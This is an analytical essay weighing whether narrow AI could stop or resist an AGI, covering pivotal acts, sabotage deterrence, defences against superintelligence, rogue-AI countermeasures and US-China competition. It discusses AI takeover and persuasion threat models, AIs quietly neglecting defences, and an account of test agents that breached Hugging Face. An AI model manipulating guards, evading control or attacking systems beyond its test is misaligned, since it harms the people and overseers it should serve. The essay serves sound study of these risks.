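A missile defence that stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles would move the attacker from the 99 per cent row to the one below, raising its chance of escaping retaliation from 13 to 82 per cent. This supports Turchin's view that a decisive advantage would need several systems working together. But the attacker would still have a nearly one in five chance of losing at least one city, which few leaders would accept.

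The assumption of independence also matters here. If all the launchers depend on one communications network, a single failure might disable the whole force, which is why cyberattacks come up so often in these arguments. But the whole force might survive if the attacker's sensors share a flaw. An attacker would have trouble knowing which was true, because it could not rehearse the operation against the real arsenal.

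Specialists disagree about how safe nuclear arsenals are from attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would let any country disarm a major nuclear power, because the attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time and the defender could develop countermeasures. The United States spent heavily in the 1980s on a shield against Soviet missiles, but *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that the effort failed to produce an impenetrable defence.

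In a 2018 report for the American research organisation RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can really do. A country that wrongly believed an enemy could find its submarines might launch early in a crisis. Narrow AI could therefore cause a nuclear war even if it gave no country the ability to win one. Turchin and colleagues claim that a narrow program for calculating nuclear scenarios could let a superpower strike with little risk of retaliation, but they offer no evidence that the calculation is possible.

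### Is any safe AI strong enough?

Turchin's plan is what writers on AI safety call a pivotal act, one action that changes the world enough to end the danger from uncontrolled AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody could perform one with a safe, weak system. He gives the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power would be necessary and does not propose doing it.

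A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be too weak to be dangerous. The act must be powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world a year later. And it must be something that people cannot do until they have better AI. Yudkowsky claims that nothing meets all three conditions, and that there is no reason to expect anything to.

He also argues that methods that solve hard problems well tend to work on other problems too, so engineers cannot easily build a system with only the one powerful ability they want. A system that could design the machines for destroying every processor could probably design much else. AlphaFold is some evidence against this, since it is superhuman at a difficult scientific task and does nothing dangerous by itself. But predicting the shape of a protein is far from enough to end the danger of AGI.

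Turchin's proposal looks like a possible counterexample, because narrow codebreaking and surveillance systems would not take over the world on their own. But it may not meet the second condition, since a one-year lead is enough only if its holder can build a permanent police system in that time. It may not meet the third either. Governments could already restrict the largest data centres by agreement or by force, but they lack the will and trust to do it, and better narrow AI would not necessarily supply them. Turchin himself describes the plan as starting a war against the whole world, so it is safe only in the sense that the software would remain under control.

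Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that looking for a single pivotal act is a mistake. He argued that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could speed up safety research, demonstrate the risks convincingly to governments, and do the profitable work that an uncontrolled AI might otherwise have used to grow.

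Christiano also objects that the power needed to impose a limited policy, such as controls on computers, would let a company dictate anything else it wanted, and that states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world secretly and how strongly governments would react. He considers ordinary political pressure for the same policy more likely to work.

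Andrew Critch made a similar case in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, two months before *AGI Ruin*. He argues that a laboratory that plans to shut down all its competitors gives them a reason to distrust it and race against it, even if it never carries out the plan. He would prefer that many institutions share the work and that outside authorities, such as governments, do the enforcing. The same objection applies to Turchin's intelligence service, whose rivals would have good reason to speed up their own AGI projects if they discovered its plan.

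These replies are of limited help to an actor with narrow AI. Christiano's argument is about well-aligned AI systems in general, including very capable ones, and neither he nor Critch claims that narrow AI would defeat an AGI. But their replies weaken the assumption that only one overwhelming act can end the danger. If enough governments agreed to limit AGI, narrow tools for inspecting data centres might be sufficient, and nobody would need a decisive advantage.

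### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also stop a rival's AGI project without conquering anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

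The argument begins with fear. If a rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, other states may be at its mercy. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens their survival, so they have a strong reason to act before the project succeeds. The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

| Step | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building |
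| Covert sabotage | Quietly damages training, so that the system turns out badly |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI |

None of these steps requires an AGI. States already have spies, hackers and missiles, and narrow AI could make some of them more effective. The attacker also has an advantage over the defender, because an AI project depends on large buildings, steady electricity, specialised chips and many trustworthy employees. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a buried data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

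A simple calculation shows how the threat could work. *Against racing to AGI* represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better for each state whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. The paper's table does not include sabotage. Suppose that a state racing alone has a probability *p* of being stopped, and gets 1 point if that happens:

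expected value of racing alone = 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This falls below the 3 points for mutual restraint once *p* exceeds one third. The exact threshold means little because the points only rank the states' preferences. But a threat of sabotage does not have to be certain to change a government's decision.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but they want governments to make it more stable. They say states should explain in advance which measures would follow which provocations, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to put large data centres far from cities, keep chips from terrorists, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which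 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

### Would the threat work?

Progress towards an AGI is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in a 2025 article for AI Frontiers that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem, because a government can count a rival's data centres but cannot easily see a new algorithm that makes them far more productive. It might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, objected in the same year that such deterrence lacks the clear limits and near-certain retaliation that make nuclear deterrence work.

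Speed would make these problems worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace, and supposes that they speed up progress only tenfold, which would still fit ten years of AI development into one. If a rival needed three months to notice this, agree on a response and carry it out, the project would have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and the system the rival meant to stop might already be finished. The rival would have to act before the acceleration began, when the evidence was weakest.

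Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and considers it especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AGI for domination. A government that believes its survival is at stake may go further than a quiet cyberattack, and the country it attacks may not treat a strike on a data centre as a limited act. The paper allows that carefully designed deterrence measures might be one alternative to racing, but puts more weight on cooperation.

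History gives some support to both sides. The Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without causing a war, but it only delayed the nuclear programme. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat to sabotage an AGI project is credible only if leaders would carry it out.

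### Stopping a project is not beating an AGI

If sabotage works, the narrow-AI actor has defeated only people who are still trying to build an AGI. They have ordinary guards and secrecy, and whatever AI they have built so far, so the outcome depends on which side has better spies and engineers and on how much risk its leaders will take. A finished AGI could help its owner find intruders, repair damage and plan a response, so whether narrow AI could protect a country from an existing AGI is a separate question.

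The argument for acting early relies on part of the claim it seems to refute, which is that narrow AI would probably lose an open contest with a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to threaten sabotage because they expect a state without superintelligence to be in grave danger from one that has it. Turchin wants to prevent superintelligence because he thinks nobody could control it. If they believed that narrow AI could win such a contest, the case for prevention would be much less urgent.

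The timing of an attack matters less against a human-level AGI. It would still need data centres and electricity after it was finished, and a rival could continue to attack them. Successful attacks might slow the AGI or reduce the number of copies its owner could run. That would give the rival an advantage, but it would amount to domination only if the rival could sustain the attacks indefinitely.

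Prevention also has to continue for as long as anyone wants to build an AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes its standoff as a way to gain time and as unlikely to last for decades. If general ability emerged from many separate services, as in the patchwork hypothesis, there would be no single project to sabotage, and a state trying to prevent an AGI would have to attack much of its rival's civilian economy.

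## Could narrow AI hold off an AGI without defeating it?

If sabotage and treaties fail and somebody finishes an AGI, its opponents may still be able to stop it from ruling them. Most writers on this question imagine a superintelligent AGI acting outside human control. Some of the defences they propose would work much better against a human-level AGI, and some would do little against a government that commands one.

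### Why denying victory may be easier

A country that only wants to go on governing itself has an easier task than an attacker that wants complete control of the world. It may not even need good odds. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking at all. Suppose the AI values its present position at S, control of the world at W, and the result of a failed attack at F. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

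chance of success > (S − F) / (W − F)

If W is 100, F is 0 and S is 60, the AI needs a better than 60 per cent chance of success. If S is 10, because the AI expects people to switch it off soon, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. These values are invented, but they suggest that deterrence works better on an AGI that is doing well than on one that has little to lose. Drexler has made a similar point about people and governments. According to *Drexler on AI Risk*, a forum post about one of his talks, he thinks powerful actors would not try to take over the world because others might well stop them, with bad results for the aggressor.

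Holding off an AGI is harder than it looks if a single loss is decisive, or if the contest has no time limit, because a defence that works this year has to keep working against an attacker that may be improving faster. An AGI might also settle for less than control, killing a small share of the population and threatening to continue until governments obeyed. And it might never need to attack, if companies and governments trusted it enough to give it power.

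The AI safety essay *Option control* describes the most direct objection to any defence by narrow AI, which is that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, the only safe course is to make sure that the superintelligence does not want power. Otherwise, people might arrange the world so that no takeover plan has a realistic chance, and the AI's motives would matter much less.

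### Drexler's defended world

Drexler argues that a well-prepared civilisation could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share its values, and he describes four things it would have to do.

The first is to hold design contests. Before any hostile superintelligence exists, AI services would play both sides in simulated conflicts, with a "red team" inventing attacks and a "blue team" inventing defences. The red team could use methods that may not be possible, but the blue team would have far more resources. For example, the red team might have drones that sensors can detect only at very short range, and the blue team would work out how many sensors it needed to catch them. The aim is to find defences that succeed with a large margin of safety even against such attacks.

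In the second step, the defenders build defenses based on the results of the contests, before they need them and with more equipment and computing power than seems necessary. Drexler suggests that the defenders could have an arbitrarily large advantage in planning, intelligence gathering and machines to carry out their decisions. He also points out that some software already comes with mathematical proofs of its security, and gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Such a proof covers only the properties chosen for it and assumes that the hardware works as described, but within those limits even a far more intelligent attacker can't find a flaw.

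The third step is continuous surveillance of physical capabilities. The defenders would need a reliable upper limit on what an untrusted AI could do with the machines and materials it had, but they would not have to know what it was thinking. If a building receives 10 megawatts of electricity and each AI chip, with its cooling, uses a kilowatt, the building can run at most 10,000 chips, whatever its owner claims. Better algorithms could still get more out of those chips.

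The last step is enforcement, which means using enough force to stop threats before they become serious. Drexler expects crude enforcement to require harsh measures, such as tight limits on the physical resources anyone may own, and well-designed enforcement to need only milder ones. He thinks this approach has a practical advantage over giving one AGI control of the world, since powerful countries would probably try to stop anyone who attempted that.

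Drexler's argument depends on two large assumptions. One is that the defenders' services are already superintelligent in their fields. A service can be both superintelligent and narrow, as Stockfish is in chess, but these services would have to cover weapons design, intelligence analysis, policing and much else. They would also have to identify nearly every technology that physics allows, or the design contests would miss some attacks. Services that could do all this would come close to being general AI, as Drexler accepts. His argument therefore gives little reason to think that a country with only a few good programs for air defence and codebreaking could hold off an AGI.

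The other assumption is that nobody interferes with the preparations. Drexler calls this "unopposed preparation" and expects civilisations to devote enormous resources to it. But he also thinks AI research could open a large gap between first and second place, in which case the leader would have superintelligent services and its rivals would not. He acknowledges too that people could use these services to build superintelligent agents, so one reckless user might end the period of unopposed preparation early.

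Drexler deliberately leaves politics out of his outline, including who would run worldwide security services and why others would accept them. He describes the services as impartial, but no intelligence agency is impartial now. If one country controlled the services, its rivals might see little difference between living under them and the takeover they were supposed to prevent.

### Limits that intelligence cannot overcome

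Another approach is to use defences that would hold no matter how clever the attacker was. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND propose this in their report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They argue that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and that engineers could build security on those limits.

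The paper illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan gains more abilities, Alice and Bob add more protection. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once.

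Suppose Alice encrypts a three-letter word with a one-time pad, moving each letter forward in the alphabet by its own random amount. The result could stand for any of the 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter combinations, and nothing in it makes one more likely than another. A superintelligence that intercepts it learns only that the message has three letters.

But AIvan could steal the pad or persuade Bob to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and that every attempt risks discovery. They recommend requiring several people's agreement for sensitive actions. If an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each of five guards, and the guards decide independently, its chance of persuading all of them is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The last column of the table shows the AI's chance of getting into at least one site if it tries 1,000 sites, each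 with its own five guards.

| Chance of persuading each guard | Three guards | Five guards | At least one of 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.00003% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 27% |
| 40% | 6% | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Adding guards works very well for a single site but much less well for a whole country, which has thousands of places where a break-in could do serious harm. The figures are invented, and they understate the defence's chances by assuming that a failed attempt at one site doesn't warn the others. But an argument or threat that works on one guard may work on all five, in which case the extra guards would add almost nothing.

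*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, raises this problem of scale. Its author lists weapons, food, drinking water, power stations and self-driving cars as things an AI could damage or turn against people, and doubts that anyone could surround them all with layers of trustworthy guards. Several of the safeguards that the report recommends have also failed against human opponents. For instance, Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges even though Iran had kept them disconnected from the internet.

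The commentary's other main objection is that defenders may not have enough time. The report says that engineers must test and retest security, which could take years. They might have that long if AI improves slowly, but a superintelligence that appeared within months would find most of the old weaknesses still there. It might also invent an attack that the defenders had never considered and that encryption couldn't stop, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb.

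The author still thinks people should try hardening, because a hardened power grid resists attack by an escaped AI, a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company that wants to seize power. Making an AI safe offers less protection, since anyone who obtains a copy may be able to remove its safety training. None of the work the commentary recommends needs an AGI, and much of it doesn't need AI. It recommends reducing the number of people with access to dangerous weapons, requiring more people to agree before anyone uses them, and monitoring how persuasive AI models are becoming.

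Other writers want governments to start before a crisis. In *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ali Nouri argues that the United States has concentrated on restricting chip exports and urging developers to build safe systems, and calls for a third effort, AI that actively fights back. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritise surviving the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster, whoever builds it first. Jackson (2026), also writing for RAND, treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Nobody has tested these proposed defences against an AGI.

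### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of the American government and, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly, but he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the attacker's technology improves enormously while everyone else's stays almost the same. People in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, so he argues that they should also be much better at stopping infections.

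He starts with airborne disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest strengthening of the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8, and each outbreak would die out.

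The estimates are guesses, and the result depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If clean air reached only half the places where people infect each other, it would cut total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four. The three measures together would then cut transmission by a factor of about seven, so each measles patient would infect two others and the disease would spread. Buterin also concedes that his measures would not stop some other weapons, such as tiny drones, though he thinks these would be less likely to bring a sudden and complete victory.

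In computer security, he expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, once every developer can use AI to find flaws in a program before releasing it. He supports this with a graph of falling error rates in carefully written software, but the graph is weak evidence because its figures come from a survey compiled by an AI model. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

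A flaw-finding program is a narrow tool, so this part of Drexler's argument is promising for a narrow-AI actor. But the actor's tool would have to be nearly as good as the AGI's. Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 flaws, the defender's tool finds 990 of them, and the AGI can find those and five more. Even if the defender repairs all 990, the AGI still has five ways in. Mathematical proofs of security would avoid this problem for the most important software, as he suggests.

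Buterin's answer to superhuman persuasion relies much less on narrow AI. He wants each person to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Checking a web address for signs of fraud is a narrow task, but judging whether a superintelligence is misleading a minister about a treaty requires more general intelligence. Buterin describes the adviser for that job as only "slightly less" superintelligent than the persuader. He thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions might be enough at first.

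These defences all depend on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than puppets of the AI, must control physical security. The AI must be unable to disable every country's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Even then, a country that nobody can hack, infect or deceive could still lose to a much larger army of robots. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one side is very far ahead, so he wants AI technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power.

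In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that the AIs building the defences would produce plenty of useful technology but quietly neglect whatever might stop them. In his scenario, the best AIs all want to take over, and people trust them. Another commenter makes the same point, and thinks Buterin's argument requires many more independent AI developers than the scenario has.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, replies that people could catch an AI neglecting its work. They might ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and get a separate list from human experts. If the AI missed an obvious idea, its developers would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubts that this would persuade anyone, because people would disagree about which projects mattered most, and an AI that funded many impressive ones would look cooperative.

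They also disagree about how far behind the defenders' AI could safely be. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI came up with something they had missed. Davidson thinks six months would matter little, because both the defences and the means of a takeover would take years of physical work to build. Davidson's case is stronger than Kokotajlo's if the attack needs factories and armies, but weaker if software and persuasion are enough.

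Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people rarely build defences in advance. After some chatbot users developed delusions, he asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk them out of these beliefs. His objection concerns human habits and is little guide to whether the defences would work. It is still a serious problem for Buterin and Drexler, because their proposals depend on preparing for an attack that many governments do not expect.

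### Fighting an AI that has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also considers what could be done without any preparation. He imagines a rogue AI that has copied itself around the world, can survive without human help, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

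| Option | What it might achieve | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out pulses that damage electronics | Destroy or cripple the machines the AI runs on | Buildings shield electronics; covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions; other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | The network has too many alternative routes; people depend on it; the AI would survive |
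| Tool AI | Deprive the AI of computers, or remove it from them | Nobody has built it; people might lose control of it |

Vermeer uses "tool AI" to mean narrow models with little or no agency, and he outlines two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI, much as an invasive pest eats another species' food. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on the machines it had infected and delete it.

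Vermeer expects that developers could give both kinds the necessary hacking skills, because a world that had produced such a rogue AI would presumably have the technology. He is much less sure that they could win. Digital vermin would have to change themselves faster than the rogue AI learned to remove them. Ideally they would also have an off switch, so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

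Hunter/killer AI involves a similar conflict between ability and control. It may need to adapt as freely as the AGI to beat it, and people might then lose control of it too. If its makers restrict it enough to be safe, it may be too weak to win. Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to build one that is both safe and strong enough.

The same conflict makes it doubtful that these programs would be tool AI by his own definition. A program that spreads by itself, rewrites itself and outwits an intelligent opponent has a great deal of agency, even if it has only one purpose. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to weak pivotal acts.

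The defenders might have an important advantage in computing power. The hunter/killer AI could openly use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter/killer AI, if an AI's ability depends heavily on computing power. The defenders would not have the same advantage against a government that commanded an AGI, because the government would have data centres of its own.

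Vermeer judges tool AI more likely to work than an internet shutdown or nuclear explosions, but still highly speculative. He would combine all three, attacking first with tool AI, shutting down the internet to limit the AI's spread, and using nuclear explosions as a last resort. Even together they might fail, and he concludes that preventing such a crisis is extremely important.

Vermeer's assessment is much gloomier than Drexler's, but they describe opposite situations. Drexler assumes the defenders have years to prepare and help from superintelligent AI, while Vermeer assumes they have a few days and only the tools that already exist. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or bargain with the AI. He notes that governments could coordinate their responses better if they planned them together before a crisis.

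They would also need to know who was attacking. RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with different participants acting as the American president's senior security advisers. The participants first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, says that identifying the attacker was a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that blamed a rival state for a rogue AI's attack might start a war with the wrong opponent.

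### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had responded to an intrusion earlier that week. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said it had detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own".

The attack had taken place over the weekend of 11 July. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys that one service uses to access another. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and data, but it was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner information.

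The company did not know whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated their behaviour, estimated that about 700 joined the attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented autonomous attack by AI.

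The defenders did narrow jobs with fairly general tools, large language models that could also have translated a novel or written a program. SecurityBrief UK, a news site, reports that Hugging Face used the models to separate important signals from routine ones in records of activity on its systems. Connecting those signals revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened.

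The incident is therefore evidence that people with general-purpose AI can detect and limit an attack by hundreds of AI agents, but it is much weaker evidence that people with only narrow AI could do the same. Narrow programs can spot unusual activity, as banks' fraud detectors do with card payments, but nobody has reported whether such a program alone would have noticed this attack. Defenders with only narrow AI would also have needed people to read the 17,000 events, which would have taken longer.

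METR judged that the attackers were mainly trying to understand how the test was scoring them. They were not trying to win a struggle for power. An AGI that planned to take control of a country would have much more reason to stay hidden, and a successful attack of that kind might never become public.

Hugging Face protected its public models without having to defeat the agents, which fits the idea that denial is easier than victory. But it noticed the agents only after they had obtained data and credentials, so its defence limited the damage rather than preventing it. OpenAI, which owned the agents, could contain them because it controlled the computers they ran on. A rogue AI that had copied itself onto machines around the world would have no owner with that control.

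## Is any state betting on narrow AI?

Commentators often say that the United States is racing to build AGI while China spreads existing AI through its factories, public services and armed forces. If they are right, China is the major power closest to being a narrow-AI actor, and its rivalry with the United States might show how such an actor fares against a state that has an AGI. But neither country has an undisputed AGI yet, even at human level, and Chinese companies are building general models too.

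### The case that China prefers applications

The main evidence is the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, in which China's central government, the State Council (2025), told every ministry and province to bring AI into almost all areas of the economy and society. The government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The policy's listed applications include crop breeding, farm drones, medical diagnosis, disaster warnings and national security. Its headline targets are for how widely people use AI, and none sets a date for AGI.

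Figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index are consistent with this pattern. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the United States leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in the number of models, with 50 to China's 30. China leads in robots and research publications.

Some analysts conclude that China's leaders are not trying to win a race to AGI. Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Selina Xu argued in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that China was concentrating on using the AI it had while Silicon Valley was preoccupied with AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published the same year, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing towards superintelligence.

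Even if China does prefer applications, a target is weak evidence of what it has achieved. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, complains that American observers mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian also says that they treat single examples as if they described the whole country. The State Council counts AI-powered phones and household gadgets as smart devices, so China could reach its 90 per cent target without becoming much stronger in industry or war.

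### China's general models

The AI Plus policy also calls for better basic models, new AI chips and extremely large computing clusters. A later manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for three to five general-purpose models and specialised models for every branch of industry. The Chinese government therefore treats general models as one means of spreading applied AI.

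Some Chinese companies openly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it Alibaba's primary objective in February 2025.

China's emphasis on applications may also be partly a response to a shortage of chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones, and in November 2026 it tightened its rules on renting them through data centres abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu had delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips. If the shortage explains much of the emphasis, China might put more effort into AGI once it had the chips, and AI Plus would be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders ultimately want.

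Several organisations have estimated how far behind Chinese models are. Others have compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The second comparison matters because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Inc. Russia reports one by the American standards agency NIST. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives another.

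| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
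| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 8 months |

The gap between US and Chinese AI models can look much smaller or larger depending on the test. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3 per cent in October. DeepSeek's best model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of 28 per cent on another index, where the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Scores bunch together when most good models can answer most of a test's questions, so models with similar scores on an easy test can still differ widely on harder work.

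It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months because of the chip rules and because American companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers. But the index it cites had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

On any of these estimates, China is not a narrow-AI actor in the claim's sense, because its best general models can do roughly what the best American ones could do less than a year earlier. The United States isn't one either. Even a small country can download an open-weight general model if it has the chips to run it. The American government could stop its companies from serving a hostile state, but nobody can take back a model the state has already copied.

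The rivalry is therefore between two countries that both have general AI, one with somewhat better models and the other with an ambitious plan to use its models everywhere.

### Is it better to be first or to spread AI widely?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks wide use matters more. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries become more powerful than their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by using machine manufacturing in far more industries. It could do this because it trained many ordinary engineers. Japan led in several kinds of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States made wider use of computers and stayed ahead. Each of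 these changes took decades.

Ding describes competition in AI as a sprint followed by a marathon, according to Jackson. The sprint ends when somebody builds a sufficiently advanced AI, and in the marathon countries put it to use. Suppose country A finishes the sprint first and takes 20 years to spread the system evenly through its economy. Country B gets an equally good system seven months later but spreads it in ten years. The shares of their economies that use it after *t* months are:

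A = t / 240

B = (t − 7) / 120

They are equal after 14 months, and from then on B is ahead. These figures are invented, and the result depends on B's system staying as good as A's.

Ding's theory does not imply that China will win the long-term competition. He has argued elsewhere that China is much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. AI Plus could be an attempt to correct that weakness, but its success would depend on whether ordinary firms have people who can use the technology well.

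Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the sprint to be decisive. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AGIs could do AI research themselves, fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and so produce superintelligence. The superintelligence would then speed up weapons development in the same way. He compares the result with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed much of Iraq's large army and lost only a few hundred soldiers.

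If research sped up tenfold in the leading country but not in the other, a seven-month lead would give the leader 70 months of progress, or almost six years. That is still much less than 20 or 30 years, so Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires the acceleration to continue after the first seven months and to extend from software to the design and manufacture of weapons.

| | Ding | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
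| Main source of national power | Wide use of a general-purpose technology | Being first to superintelligence |
| Time before the advantage appears | Decades | Months or a few years |
| Importance of a seven-month lag | Small, if the follower spreads AI faster | Possibly decisive |
| What a government should do | Train people and help firms adopt AI | Protect its lead and keep its laboratories' secrets |

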